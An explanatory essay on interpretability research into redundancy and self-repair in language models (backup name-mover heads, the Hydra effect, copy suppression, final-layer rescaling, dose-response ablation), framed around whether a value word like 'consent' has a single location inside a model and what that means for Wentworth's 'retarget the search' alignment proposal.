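# Redundancy and self-repair in language models, and whether a value word has a single location inside them

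## What would it mean for a value word to have one place inside a model?

Redundancy in a language model means that several of its internal parts can do the same job. In a related phenomenon called self-repair, later parts often change their output when a researcher removes one part, and so restore some of the lost performance. With redundancy and self-repair, there may be no simple answer to where in a model the meaning of a word such as "consent", "honest" or "fair" is located.

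Value words matter because companies use them in documents that state how a model ought to behave. Words used this way are called value terms. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training them. It lists "whether consent was given" among the things that should affect how heavily Claude weighs a possible harm. It also defines deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that a person has not consented to, and would not consent to if they understood what was going on. The document therefore uses the idea of consent for both harm and honesty, but a model trained on it may not use the same internal mechanism for both.

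### How a transformer arrives at an answer

Most chat assistants today use a design called the transformer. Given the prompt "The doctor asked to draw blood, and Maya agreed. Did Maya consent?", the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between tokens, so a head at the final question mark can use information from the token "agreed". The MLP processes one token at a time and consists of many neurons, each of which produces a single number. Heads, MLP layers and neurons all count as components here because a researcher can replace the output of each one separately.

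No component overwrites the vector it works on. It computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each token the residual stream. They think of it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers communicate through it. For a model with n layers, the vector at the end is

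final vector = embedding + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + … + (Aₙ + Mₙ)

where the embedding is the token's starting vector, A₁ is the combined output of the attention heads in the first layer, M₁ is the output of its MLP, and so on up the stack.

The model uses the final vector at the last token to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token. For the question about Maya, we can use the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No" as a measure. Since the final vector is a sum, this difference is very nearly a sum too, with each component adding to it or subtracting from it. The sum is not exact because the model rescales the vector before computing the logits. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) hold the scaling factor at its value from the undisturbed run, so that the contributions add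 up exactly.

An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, a hundred neurons have written to the stream for each of its dimensions. The stream's individual coordinates also have no special status, because rotating all the matrices that read from or write to it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. For both reasons, researchers looking for a concept in the stream usually look for a direction, meaning a fixed combination of coordinates. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, the length of the stream vector along a concept's direction should measure how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of that direction should push the model's behaviour accordingly. The survey reports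 good evidence that some concepts work this way and good evidence that others do not.

### Taking a part out and putting another value in

To find out what a component does, researchers ablate it, which means they replace its output with something else and let the rest of the model run. The choice of replacement matters a good deal. Zero ablation puts in a vector of zeros, so a head that normally carries information from "agreed" to the question mark adds nothing there. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) objects that zero is an arbitrary value and that there is no reason to expect it to be a component's resting state. Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over a set of prompts, so the head's output is the same whether Maya agreed or refused. Resample ablation puts in the component's output from a different prompt, so the head adds at the question mark what it added when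 Maya refused.

Mean and resample ablation keep the model closer to its normal operating conditions. However, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), they delete only the information that varies across the chosen prompts and preserve whatever is constant. If every prompt is about somebody giving or withholding consent, mean ablation removes the information about whether Maya consented but preserves the information that the subject is consent. So if the model still produces sensible text about consent, that doesn't show that the ablated component was irrelevant to consent.

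Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, a more general technique described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024). The experimenter runs the model on one prompt and saves its internal outputs, then runs it on a similar prompt, replacing one component's output with the saved one, and measures how far the answer moves. They then repeat this for each of the other components. With Maya, the experimenter would insert outputs from the "agreed" prompt one at a time into the run on the "refused" prompt and check whether the answer moves towards "Yes". This shows which outputs are enough to bring the "Yes" back. Patching from "refused" into "agreed" shows which outputs the "Yes" depends on, and these may not be the same ones.

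The result of such an experiment depends on the pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example "The Colosseum is in". Patching in values from the same words in Italian shows where the model keeps track of the language, while patching in values from "The Louvre is in" shows where it processes the landmark. Likewise, a component that flips the answer between "agreed" and "refused" may be tracking consent or only those two verbs. A second pair, such as "Maya agreed at breakfast" and "Maya agreed at gunpoint", helps because the verb is the same but only the first describes consent. If a component matters for both pairs, the evidence that it tracks consent is much stronger.

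There is one more distinction to make, between two ways of measuring how much a component matters. McGrath and colleagues take both from the theory of causal inference. In terms of points lost from the score:

total effect = normal score − score with the component replaced and everything after it recomputed

direct effect = normal score − score with the component replaced and everything else held at its normal output

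Suppose a head at the question mark adds 2 points to the score for "Yes" through its own output, so its direct effect is 2. If we replace that output, let the later layers respond, and see the score drop by only 0.6, the head's total effect is 0.6 and the later layers have made up the other 1.4. These numbers are invented, but McGrath and colleagues found that the pattern is common. The total effect can also be larger than the direct effect. A head at the token "agreed" has no direct effect on the answer, because a later head has to carry its output to the question mark, but its total effect may still be large.

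### Three claims in one sentence

With this much in hand, the sentence "the model has a place for consent" turns out to be ambiguous between at least three claims.

It may mean that a single component, such as a particular attention head, computes whether Maya consented, and the model has no other source for that information. Ablating that head should then leave the model unable to answer the question but keep its other abilities intact. People tend to have this in mind when they talk about finding "the consent neuron".

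It may mean instead that one direction at one layer carries consent. Many components may contribute to it, but their combined result at layer 20, say, lies along a single line in the residual stream, and everything that later depends on consent reads it from there. Flipping the vector along that line should then make the model treat Maya as having refused, in every respect. Finding a direction that works is not enough to establish this. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, for example, but Barez and colleagues caution that it may be only one of many internal representations of refusal, spread over several layers and components.

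The remaining possibility is that consent is a causal variable, a quantity that researchers can set by intervening and whose value determines what the model does next, whichever parts of the model carry it. Researchers test for this with a version of patching called an interchange intervention. They choose a set of activations thought to carry the variable, swap them between two prompts, and check whether the output changes as it should if the variable itself had changed. The set can come from a single head or from fifty heads spread over a dozen layers.

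This last claim can be true when the other two are false. For example, a model could have a head at layer 10 that computes whether Maya consented and writes the result along one direction, and a head at layer 14 that computes it again from the story and writes it along another. A component at layer 12 would use only the first result, a component at layer 16 would use only the second, and both would add points to "Yes". Nothing else in the model would represent whether she consented.

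Consent is one quantity in this model, but two heads carry it, one at layer 10 and one at layer 14. If we ablate the head at layer 10, the head at layer 14 still supplies the answer, so no single component carries consent. No direction at any one layer controls the whole answer either. If we edit the stream at layer 11, the component at layer 12 follows the edit, but the head at layer 14 then writes the old result again. If we edit it at layer 15, the component at layer 12 has already added its points. But if we replace the outputs of both heads with the ones they give when Maya refuses, the model runs from there on as though Maya had refused.

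The claim about a variable is the least strict about location, but it is harder to establish than it looks. The researcher has to know all the carriers, and the swap has to work on stories told in quite different words because, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, a patching result holds only for the kind of prompts used to produce it. If the model denies after the swap that Maya consented but still treats the blood test as acceptable, either the researcher has missed a carrier or the model has no single variable for consent.

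### Why anyone wants such a place

If consent had a known location inside a model, an engineer could inspect it during a conversation to check whether the model had detected that somebody said no, rather than rely on the model's output. The engineer could also compare the model's concept with the one in the written document, for instance on whether agreement under threat counts as consent. The larger hope is control. The boldest version of that hope comes from John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

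Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, calls the proposal "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes first that the AI ends up with an internal concept for whatever we want it to aim at, such as human values, what the user intends, or corrigibility (roughly, openness to correction). This assumption is based on Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which *Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* summarises as the idea that a wide variety of minds will arrive at approximately the same high-level concepts. The proposal also assumes that training produces a general-purpose search process inside the AI that takes a goal, looks for ways to achieve it, and would work as well with a different goal.

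Given both, one finds the search process and the internal concept that matches the intended target, then rewires the search, or sets its input, so that the concept becomes its goal. Wentworth's main argument for this is that it removes the inner alignment problem altogether, the risk that a system ends up pursuing a goal other than the one its training was meant to instil. Choosing a good target remains as hard as before, and Wentworth does not think the scheme is robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

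Much of the dispute over the proposal has been about the search. In the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, one commenter expected capable systems to rely on shortcuts specific to their task. Another pointed out that if the chess program Stockfish were asked to maximise the number of its pawns instead of winning, its tables of solved endgames would become useless. Wentworth answered that people redirect their own problem-solving all the time, and listed a colleague's assignments, such as housing 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The first commenter eventually accepted that a system could be built along these lines, but added that it was unclear where "concepts" would be located in it.

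That remark matters here because the procedure assumes a concept that someone can find and that the search can take as its input. If a single direction carried consent, the rewiring would be almost mechanical, since that direction could be fed into the goal slot. With many carriers, whoever does the rewiring must know which ones the search would use. The search also has to evaluate plans that nobody has carried out yet, so it needs whatever machinery computes consent for new cases, not just a value that records whether Maya agreed to a blood test. Wentworth allows for some of this, and expects the first step to be less like picking out an existing concept than like writing out the target in the AI's own conceptual language. That relaxes the demand for a ready-made concept of the target, but the person doing the writing still has to find the words of that language inside the model.

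The plan has not changed much since. In *The Plan*, Wentworth's (2025) final steps are still to look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and to retarget the search on it. A commenter there doubts the first of these steps because concepts such as "love" or "humor" may be natural for human minds but much less so for an AI. Others doubt that small edits to a model could reliably change its values.

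Wentworth's own theory of concepts, though, does not require a concept to sit in one place. In the standard example, a gas in a box, anyone can work out roughly the same energy from many small portions of the gas, and it is still one quantity. On this account, information that travels any distance has to be present many times over, so redundancy is part of what distinguishes a natural concept. The theory is mainly about the physical world, and Wentworth says that how a neural network represents such quantities is still a wide-open question.

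## What happens when an important part of a language model is removed?

In the invented model that judged whether Maya consented, ablating one head did not remove the answer, because a second head supplied it again. Researchers came across the first well-documented case of this in a real model in 2022, on a much simpler task than judging consent, while checking whether they had found every head that did a certain job.

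The studies that established self-repair appeared between 2022 and 2024. The first used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. The studies are now dated, but they still matter because later work uses their terms and often their test sentences.

### A sentence about Mary and John

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain fully how the language model GPT-2 small does one simple task. They gave it unfinished sentences about two people, one of whom hands something to the other. In the best-known example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends with "John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so they called the task indirect object identification. One can solve the task by listing the names so far, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting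 the one that remains. They measured the model's performance by subtracting the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one, just as one can subtract "No" from "Yes" for the question about Maya. Over 100,000 sentences, this margin averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's answer. They replaced each head's output with what that head produced on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the paths that reach the model's output without passing through other heads. This comes close to measuring the head's direct effect, although the MLP layers could still respond to the change.

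Three heads stood out, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero). At the end of the sentence these heads attend mainly to "Mary", and they copy whatever name they attend to, so Wang and colleagues called them name-mover heads. To check the copying, they took the model's early representation of a single name and passed it through each head's weights. The same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

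Some heads in earlier layers detect that "John" occurs twice and make the name movers attend to it less. Two late heads, 10.7 and 11.10, work against the answer by lowering the score of the name they attend to. The circuit, meaning the set of components that together produce the behaviour, has 26 heads.

Because three heads did the same job, Wang and colleagues wondered whether they had missed others. They ablated all three at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences containing three different names. The margin fell by only 5%, though it should have collapsed with no name mover left.

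They then repeated their search in the damaged model. Heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors, and Wang and colleagues labelled eight of them backup name-mover heads. That number depends partly on their selection rule, which they describe as arbitrary. They kept heads whose effect exceeded 2% and that did not already belong to another group. Four of the eight behave much like the name movers, two copy both names equally, one prefers the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its score.

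The discovery also meant that a good explanation of a model had to do more than reproduce its behaviour. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough. A researcher who finds only one of them can reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly but will wrongly predict what happens when that circuit is removed. Wang and colleagues therefore tested their circuit's completeness by ablating the same heads in the circuit and in the whole model and comparing the margins. The circuit did well when they picked the heads at random or removed a whole class of them. But when they searched for the most damaging set of heads, the two margins differed by as much as 3.09 points, compared with an original margin of 3.56. Even with the backup heads included, the circuit left out much of what the model could fall back on.

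### What the backup heads are worth

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the same circuit again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, a paper mainly about a method for finding backup components. They set outputs to zero instead of to an average and used a single sentence template, so their numbers differ somewhat from the originals. With nothing removed, the margin was 2.57, and removing the three name movers reduced it by 11%.

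| Heads removed | Losses from removing each head alone, added up | Loss from removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Either group looks dispensable while the other is in place. Removing both halves the model's margin, a loss 1.9 times the sum of the separate losses. For a random set of heads of the same size, the separate losses add up to roughly the joint loss. Testing components one at a time and adding up the results therefore badly underestimates the effect of removing components like these together.

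Half the margin also remains. With all eleven heads removed, the model still got 71% of the sentences right, so the documented backups cannot be the only ones.

Gong and colleagues also tracked where the support for the right name came from. In the intact model, the three name movers directly added 2.52 points and the eight backups 0.57, while the other 133 heads together subtracted 0.77. After the name movers were removed, the backups added 1.68 and the other heads added 0.39. The backups thus gained 1.11 points and the other heads 1.16, so only about half of the recovery came from the backups.

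Wang and colleagues had already seen part of this swing. After the ablation, the two heads that oppose the answer opposed it less, and head 10.7 began to support it. Researchers dispute whether this amounts to one part taking over from another. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent self-repair is the weakening of opposition that was already present.

The backups' response does help preserve the model's answer, though. Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that the backups could not respond to the ablation. The margin dropped by a further 0.57.

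Such parts are easy to miss. Head 10.6, for example, attends to "Mary" in the intact model but adds only 0.07 points to the margin. After the name movers are removed, it adds 0.21. A researcher who ranked the heads by their contribution to the intact model would have put this one far down the list.

### The Hydra effect

In 2023 McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of response on a different task and in a larger model, so it is not limited to one sentence pattern in one small model. They used a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The prompts were 1,209 incomplete statements of fact from a dataset called Counterfact. A typical prompt names the baseball player Honus Wagner and stops just before the sport. The researchers ablated either all the attention heads in a layer or its MLP, rather than single heads, and always at the last token.

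They measured each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the most likely token. For the direct effect, they put the layer's output through unembedding, the model's final step, which turns a vector into logits. For the total effect, they used resample ablation, replacing the layer's output with its output from each of 15 other prompts in turn.

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and most layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. It should be at least as large, because an ablation removes whatever the layer adds to the answer and may also remove information that later layers use. Outside the last layers, the two measures were barely correlated, so a layer could look important by one and unimportant by the other.

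To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer and then unembedded the output of every layer after it. In their main example, when they removed the attention heads of layer 18, the attention heads of layer 20 added far more to the answer than they had in the intact model, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. In a footnote, they note that the comparison is imperfect, since sometimes only one head becomes more important and the model still ends up worse off on average. Some later MLP layers, which had been lowering the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less after the ablation.

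To measure how much of the loss later layers restored, McGrath and colleagues plotted the compensation against the direct effect for each layer, over all the prompts, and fitted a straight line. The slope is the number of points restored for each point lost. It was below one for every layer past the 13th, so removing a layer still did harm, but much less than its direct effect would suggest. Compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where later attention layers contributed more and MLPs opposed them less, together restoring about 70% of the loss.

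In the same analysis, the compensation at layer 23 rises and falls with the direct effect, which accounts for 92% of its variation. The compensation is therefore predictable at that layer, but this doesn't mean that the model recovers 92% of the loss. Almost all of the compensation there came from MLP layers whose effect weakened, and hardly any from attention layers whose effect grew.

McGrath and colleagues also showed that self-repair does not require dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. They found self-repair in DeepMind's Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout. Wang and colleagues, who offered the first explanation for self-repair, had suspected that dropout led models to develop backup components.

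It is unclear why a model would use parameters to protect against losing a layer, since no layer is removed in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that keep working when this happens. They did not test this.

### Measuring repair one head at a time

Both studies had used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned to ordinary text and to single heads, and gave self-repair the definition that others have since used:

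self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Their example is a head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. They replace its output with the one it gives on unrelated text. That output has almost nothing to do with the token in question, so the head's direct effect drops to about zero, a change of −0.5. If nothing else in the model responded, the logit would fall by 0.5 too. Suppose it falls by only 0.2. Then

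self-repair = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

and the rest of the model has made up three fifths of the loss.

By the same formula, self-repair can also exceed the head's contribution or be negative. If the logit of that token rose by 0.1 after the ablation, self-repair would be 0.6, and the model would be doing better without the head. If the logit fell by 0.8, self-repair would be −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this last case downstream breakage rather than repair, because later components depended on the head's output and now perform worse.

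The researchers ran the measurement on Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model, across a million tokens from The Pile, its training dataset. At each token they recorded every head's direct effect on the correct next token, then ablated the heads one by one and recorded the new logit. They repeated this with other models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. Each head matters for only a small share of tokens, so they also examined the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

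Self-repair occurred in every model family, mostly for attention heads in the later layers, and was partial on average. It occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, which have no attention or MLP layer after them, only the final rescaling of the vector.

The averages hide wide variation between tokens, however. Rushing and Nanda plotted four heads of a smaller Pythia model over 5,000 individual tokens each. For the same head, repair ranged from almost none of the direct effect on some tokens to more than all of it on others. One head had a sizeable direct effect on many tokens, but that effect barely predicted how the logit would change when they removed the head. They conclude that a rule such as "late heads are repaired by 70%" is plainly false.

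The 70% from the Chinchilla model is the average response to removing a whole layer in the middle of one model, measured on statements of fact. It is a poor guide to what happens with a particular head on a particular sentence. Percentages of this kind are also easily distorted. When a head's direct effect is close to zero, dividing by it gives enormous values, and a few of these can dominate an average. Rushing and Nanda had to restrict themselves to tokens with large direct effects and cap the percentages before they could summarise one of their results.

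Some heads seem to have no backup. Rushing and Nanda mention heads that look up the previous token and heads that continue a repeated sequence, though they call this evidence anecdotal. They also report that the backup name movers of GPT-2 small copy names in more general text even when nothing is ablated. So these heads have the ability all along but don't use it much in sentences like the one about Mary and John.

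Partial repair is often tolerable for researchers who only want to know which heads belong to a circuit. A few heads matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out when other components compensate for most of the effect of removing them. Borderline heads are easier to misclassify, because a head whose loss is well compensated may fall below the threshold while a less useful head without such compensation stays above it.

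### Less repair in larger models

The effect of removing a part seems to depend on the model's size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ran the name task on six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. These models are suited to comparing sizes because they were trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, the researchers zeroed the heads that find the right name and raise its score, starting with the strongest.

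Removing the ten strongest heads does more damage in some models than in others, so the researchers compared the models at the point where the removed heads had accounted for exactly 0.5 points of the margin. In the smallest model, the remaining components made up for about 0.55 points, leaving the margin slightly higher than before the damage. In the largest, 0.38 of the 0.5 points stayed lost, so only about a quarter came back. The researchers saw a similar trend in a second model family, OPT. They explain it by how strongly parts of the intact model already lower the score of its own answer, an effect that is stronger in smaller models.

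Gupta and colleagues also tried a milder kind of damage based on quantization, which companies often use to make a model cheaper to run by storing its weights at lower precision. They rounded the weights of ten name-finding heads in the smallest model to 4 bits, using a deliberately crude method. The heads kept working, but their direct contribution fell by 1.70 points, while the margin fell by only 0.54. Self-repair can therefore hide damage from an ordinary engineering step as well as from deleting a component outright, and a company that tests the step on a small model may get a different result on a large one.

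The Pythia result shows that the near-complete repair in GPT-2 small is a poor guide to larger models, even on the same task. It doesn't establish that self-repair fades away as models grow. McGrath and colleagues found about 70% self-repair in a model with 7 billion parameters, much more than the Pythia trend suggests. They tested facts instead of names, removed whole layers instead of selected heads, and replaced outputs with other outputs instead of zeros. Any of these differences could explain the gap. The Pythia trend also stops at 12 billion parameters, far below the size of today's leading models.

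### Names, facts and next tokens

These experiments tested how well models predict which of two names comes next, how a factual statement ends, and which token follows in ordinary text. Each task has one token to score, so the experimenters could measure the damage from its logit. None of the tasks involved a value word. To judge whether Maya consented, however, a model may have to combine who asked, what she was told, what she agreed to and whether anyone threatened her. Its judgment can then show up in a "Yes", in a refusal to help somebody, or in the advice it gives three paragraphs later.

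The measurements would also miss some of the components that matter most for such a judgment. Rushing and Nanda studied only the repair of direct effects, which they call a strong limitation of their work. That leaves out heads such as the one at the token "agreed", which affects the answer only through later heads. If the model had a backup for that head, their formula would not detect it.

Wang and colleagues give another reason to be careful about calling two heads copies of each other. They think training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, and that parts look more redundant when researchers examine only a narrow range of a model's behavior. Two heads that behave the same way on every sentence about Mary and John may do different things elsewhere. Similarly, two heads that both registered consent to a blood test might respond differently to a contract signed under pressure.

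McGrath and colleagues found that when the attention heads of layer 20 made up for those of layer 18, they restored points to the answer's score. Layer 18 may also have written information that other layers use, and the researchers could not tell from the experiment whether layer 20 replaced that too. This would matter a lot for consent. A model might lose the head that worked out whether Maya consented and still answer "Yes", because a later head restores the score of that one token. The part of the model that determines whether the blood test was acceptable could then lack the information it used to receive.

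## Do other parts take over, or were they already pushing the other way?

An answer can survive the loss of a component because another component supplies the same information, as in the invented model with two consent heads. But it can also survive when there is no second source. Suppose one head adds 2 points to "Yes" for Maya, and a later neuron reads that head's output and subtracts 1.4. If we ablate the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so "Yes" loses only 0.6 points. A backup head that supplied 1.4 points after the ablation would produce the same drop, even though only one part of this model computes whether Maya consented.

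Self-repair is therefore poor evidence of a second copy until we know how it happens. Researchers have described several mechanisms, and one group argues that nearly all of them are the same.

### Copy suppression

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two heads that lower the logit of the right name in the sentence about Mary and John, has the best understood mechanism. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) showed that it does much the same on ordinary text. For example, when the model reads "All's fair in love and", its earlier parts predict "love" again. Head 10.7 responds to that prediction by attending to the "love" already in the text and lowering the word's logit, which helps "war" become the top prediction.

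Much of the evidence comes from the head's weights. In a simplified setting, for 96% of the vocabulary, the head attends most strongly to the token the model is predicting. For 85% of the vocabulary, the token it attends to is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except these two operations, and this preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions over a large sample of web text.

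In the name task, the name movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its score, though not by enough to change the answer. Ablating the name movers weakens that prediction, so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" less and lowers its score less, and the margin recovers somewhat. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution to the margin rose after the ablation. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the two that oppose the answer, accounted for 39% of the total rise.

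These two heads can also make up for each other. If head 10.7 is missing, the predicted word keeps its high score, so head 11.10 has more to suppress. In this case, the repair pushes the answer's score back down.

When the name movers predict "Mary", heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend more to that name, while the backup heads attend less to it. Backup heads raise the score of whichever name they attend to, so in the intact model the name movers' output limits how much the backup heads raise the score of "Mary". Removing the name movers lets the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and copy it.

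The backup heads also seem to respond to a different signal. McDougall and colleagues took the change that later heads received after the ablation and removed the part along the direction for the word "Mary". Most backup heads behaved almost as they had without this edit, so the signal they use to detect that the name movers are active is mostly something other than the prediction of "Mary".

### The final rescaling

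Part of self-repair comes from how the model rescales its final vector, rather than from any head or neuron. Before a model computes its logits, it divides this vector by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. The output of a late component often points in roughly the same direction as the vector it is added to, so removing it usually makes the vector shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which makes everything left in the vector larger.

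For a head in the last layer, with nothing after it that could respond, Rushing and Nanda derive

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

The first term is the boost to the score the token already had, and the second is the loss of the head, slightly magnified. Take a token with a logit of 12 and a head whose direct effect is 0.5, and suppose that S/S′ is 1.02 after the ablation. Then

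change in logit = 0.02 × 12 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = 0.24 − 0.51 = −0.27

A 2% change in scale nearly halves the loss of 0.5 expected from the head's direct effect. Zero ablation can shorten the vector by about 5%. With a ratio of 1.05, the same formula gives a gain of 0.075, so removing a helpful head would appear to improve the model slightly. Rushing and Nanda observed such gains when they zeroed a head in the last layer of a small Pythia model.

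The researchers checked which way the scale changed when they ablated another last-layer head of the same model, using the tokens where that head mattered most. The scale fell on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Across several models, rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This figure is rough because rescaling made up for more than the whole effect on many tokens, and the researchers had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100. The average therefore partly reflects how often rescaling overshot.

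The result also depends on the score the experimenter chooses. Rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it adds little to the gap between two tokens with similar logits. In the name task, where the average margin is 3.56, a ratio of 1.02 adds about 0.07 to the margin, compared with 0.24 for the single logit of 12. Rescaling also can't turn a wrong answer into a right one, because multiplying every logit by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. If a model still outputs that Maya consented after losing an important head, rescaling may have kept the score high, but it added no information about Maya.

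### Neurons that cancel earlier output

Real models contain components that act like the neuron that subtracted 1.4 points at the start of this section. Rushing and Nanda call this subtraction erasure and its loss anti-erasure. In their example, one component adds x to a logit and a later component, responding to the first, subtracts 0.7x. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. By the usual formula, this is 0.7x of self-repair, but nothing has been restored, because the two components together added only 0.3x. The first component's direct effect of x overstated its net contribution to the logit.

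To find such neurons, they ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of a small Pythia model and looked for the neuron in that layer that compensated for most of what was lost on each token. This neuron usually worked against the right token in the intact model and did so less strongly after the ablation, even though the layer as a whole helped that token.

A few neurons can account for a sizeable part of the repair. In a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, the most helpful of the last layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least a tenth of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the most helpful neurons usually differ from one text to the next. In the Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Roughly 40% of the neurons in the last layers also shifted a little, and many of these shifts cancelled out, so a short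 list of erasing neurons leaves out part of what the layer does.

### Ablation as a dose

In both copy suppression and erasure, the part that seems to help after ablation was working against the answer beforehand. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this explains self-repair in general. They think some parts of the intact model oppose an important component with a fixed strength, and ablating that component merely removes the opposition.

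The researchers varied the damage by degrees, because a single deletion shows a part only before and after. With just those two points, a part that switches on in response to damage would look the same as one that always responds in proportion. They gave four chat models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, statements to judge true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one fact, such as the city where a landmark stands. In every model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. When the researchers gave these core neurons the values they had on the partner statement, the model's total score for correct verdicts fell by 53% to 57%.

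They then put every possible intervention on a core neuron on one scale, which they call the dose:

λ = 2 × (m − v) / Δ

Here v is the value the experimenter puts in, m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the original statement and its partner, and Δ is its value on the partner minus its value on the original. A dose of +1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on the partner, and 0 is the midpoint, which favours neither verdict.

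Suppose a neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Then m is 3 and Δ is −2. Replacing the neuron's value with 3, the average of the two, gives a dose of 0. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of 2 × 3 / (−2) = −3, which is far past the value for the false statement. Zero ablation can therefore act as a strong signal for the opposite verdict rather than simply switching the neuron off.

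For each later part they measured E, the number of points it adds to the margin for the correct verdict, by swapping in its output from the partner statement under the matching dose. They found that

E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ is how strongly the part responds to the core, and "own" is what it contributes when the core carries no signal either way. With invented values of 0.5 for own and −1.5 for γ, the law gives:

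| Dose | Value of the core neuron | Points the later part adds |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | normal | 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0 |
| 0 | midpoint | 0.5 |
| −1 | taken from the partner statement | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 |

If an experimenter moved the core from its normal value to the midpoint, this part would go from subtracting one point to adding half a point. Only the core's value would have changed, and both numbers in the law would be the same as before, even though the 1.5-point increase would look like the part had changed how it responds in order to make a repair.

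The researchers examined 81 directions that come after the core and so can respond to it, most of them the outputs of single neurons. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of these. It was negative for 52, which the researchers call counterweights, and positive for 16, which they call relays because they pass on the core's signal. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold.

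To test the law, they fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict the contribution at +½ and −½. The lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation at those doses, depending on the model. The size of the effect differed widely between models. With the core fully swapped, a single neuron in the Gemma model restored 17% of the lost margin on true statements and 25% on false ones. The most prominent counterweight in the Llama model restored very little, and the one in the Qwen model still lowered the score for the correct verdict, but by less than before.

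The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small, swapping the outputs of two name movers, 9.6 and 9.9. Ten heads of the published circuit come late enough to respond. Seven of these followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, the copy suppressor, had the steepest slope at −0.89, seven times the next largest. Of the other three heads, two barely responded and head 11.10 had a curved response. The curve straightened when the researchers also held head 10.7 at its swapped value, because head 11.10 had been reacting to the name movers largely through head 10.7.

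The dose scale may also explain some of the token-to-token noise that Rushing and Nanda found. Mean ablation gives an average dose near zero over a balanced set of statements, but on individual pairs the dose reached 5, well outside the range of values the neurons normally take. Resample ablation with statements of the same kind gives a dose near +1 or near −1, depending on whether the replacement activations come from a true statement. The same ablation can therefore give two prompts very different doses.

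Ahmad and colleagues picked directions whose weights raise or lower the scores of words such as "true", "false" and "wrong", so the ratio of 52 to 16 describes that selection and could differ for another. The experiments with large models cover one task and one position in the text. The law holds only between +1 and −1, and beyond that the response levels off. The new doses lay between those already fitted, and a gentle curve predicted them better than a straight line did. The evidence therefore supports a smooth, roughly proportional response and counts against the tested directions acting as a switch.

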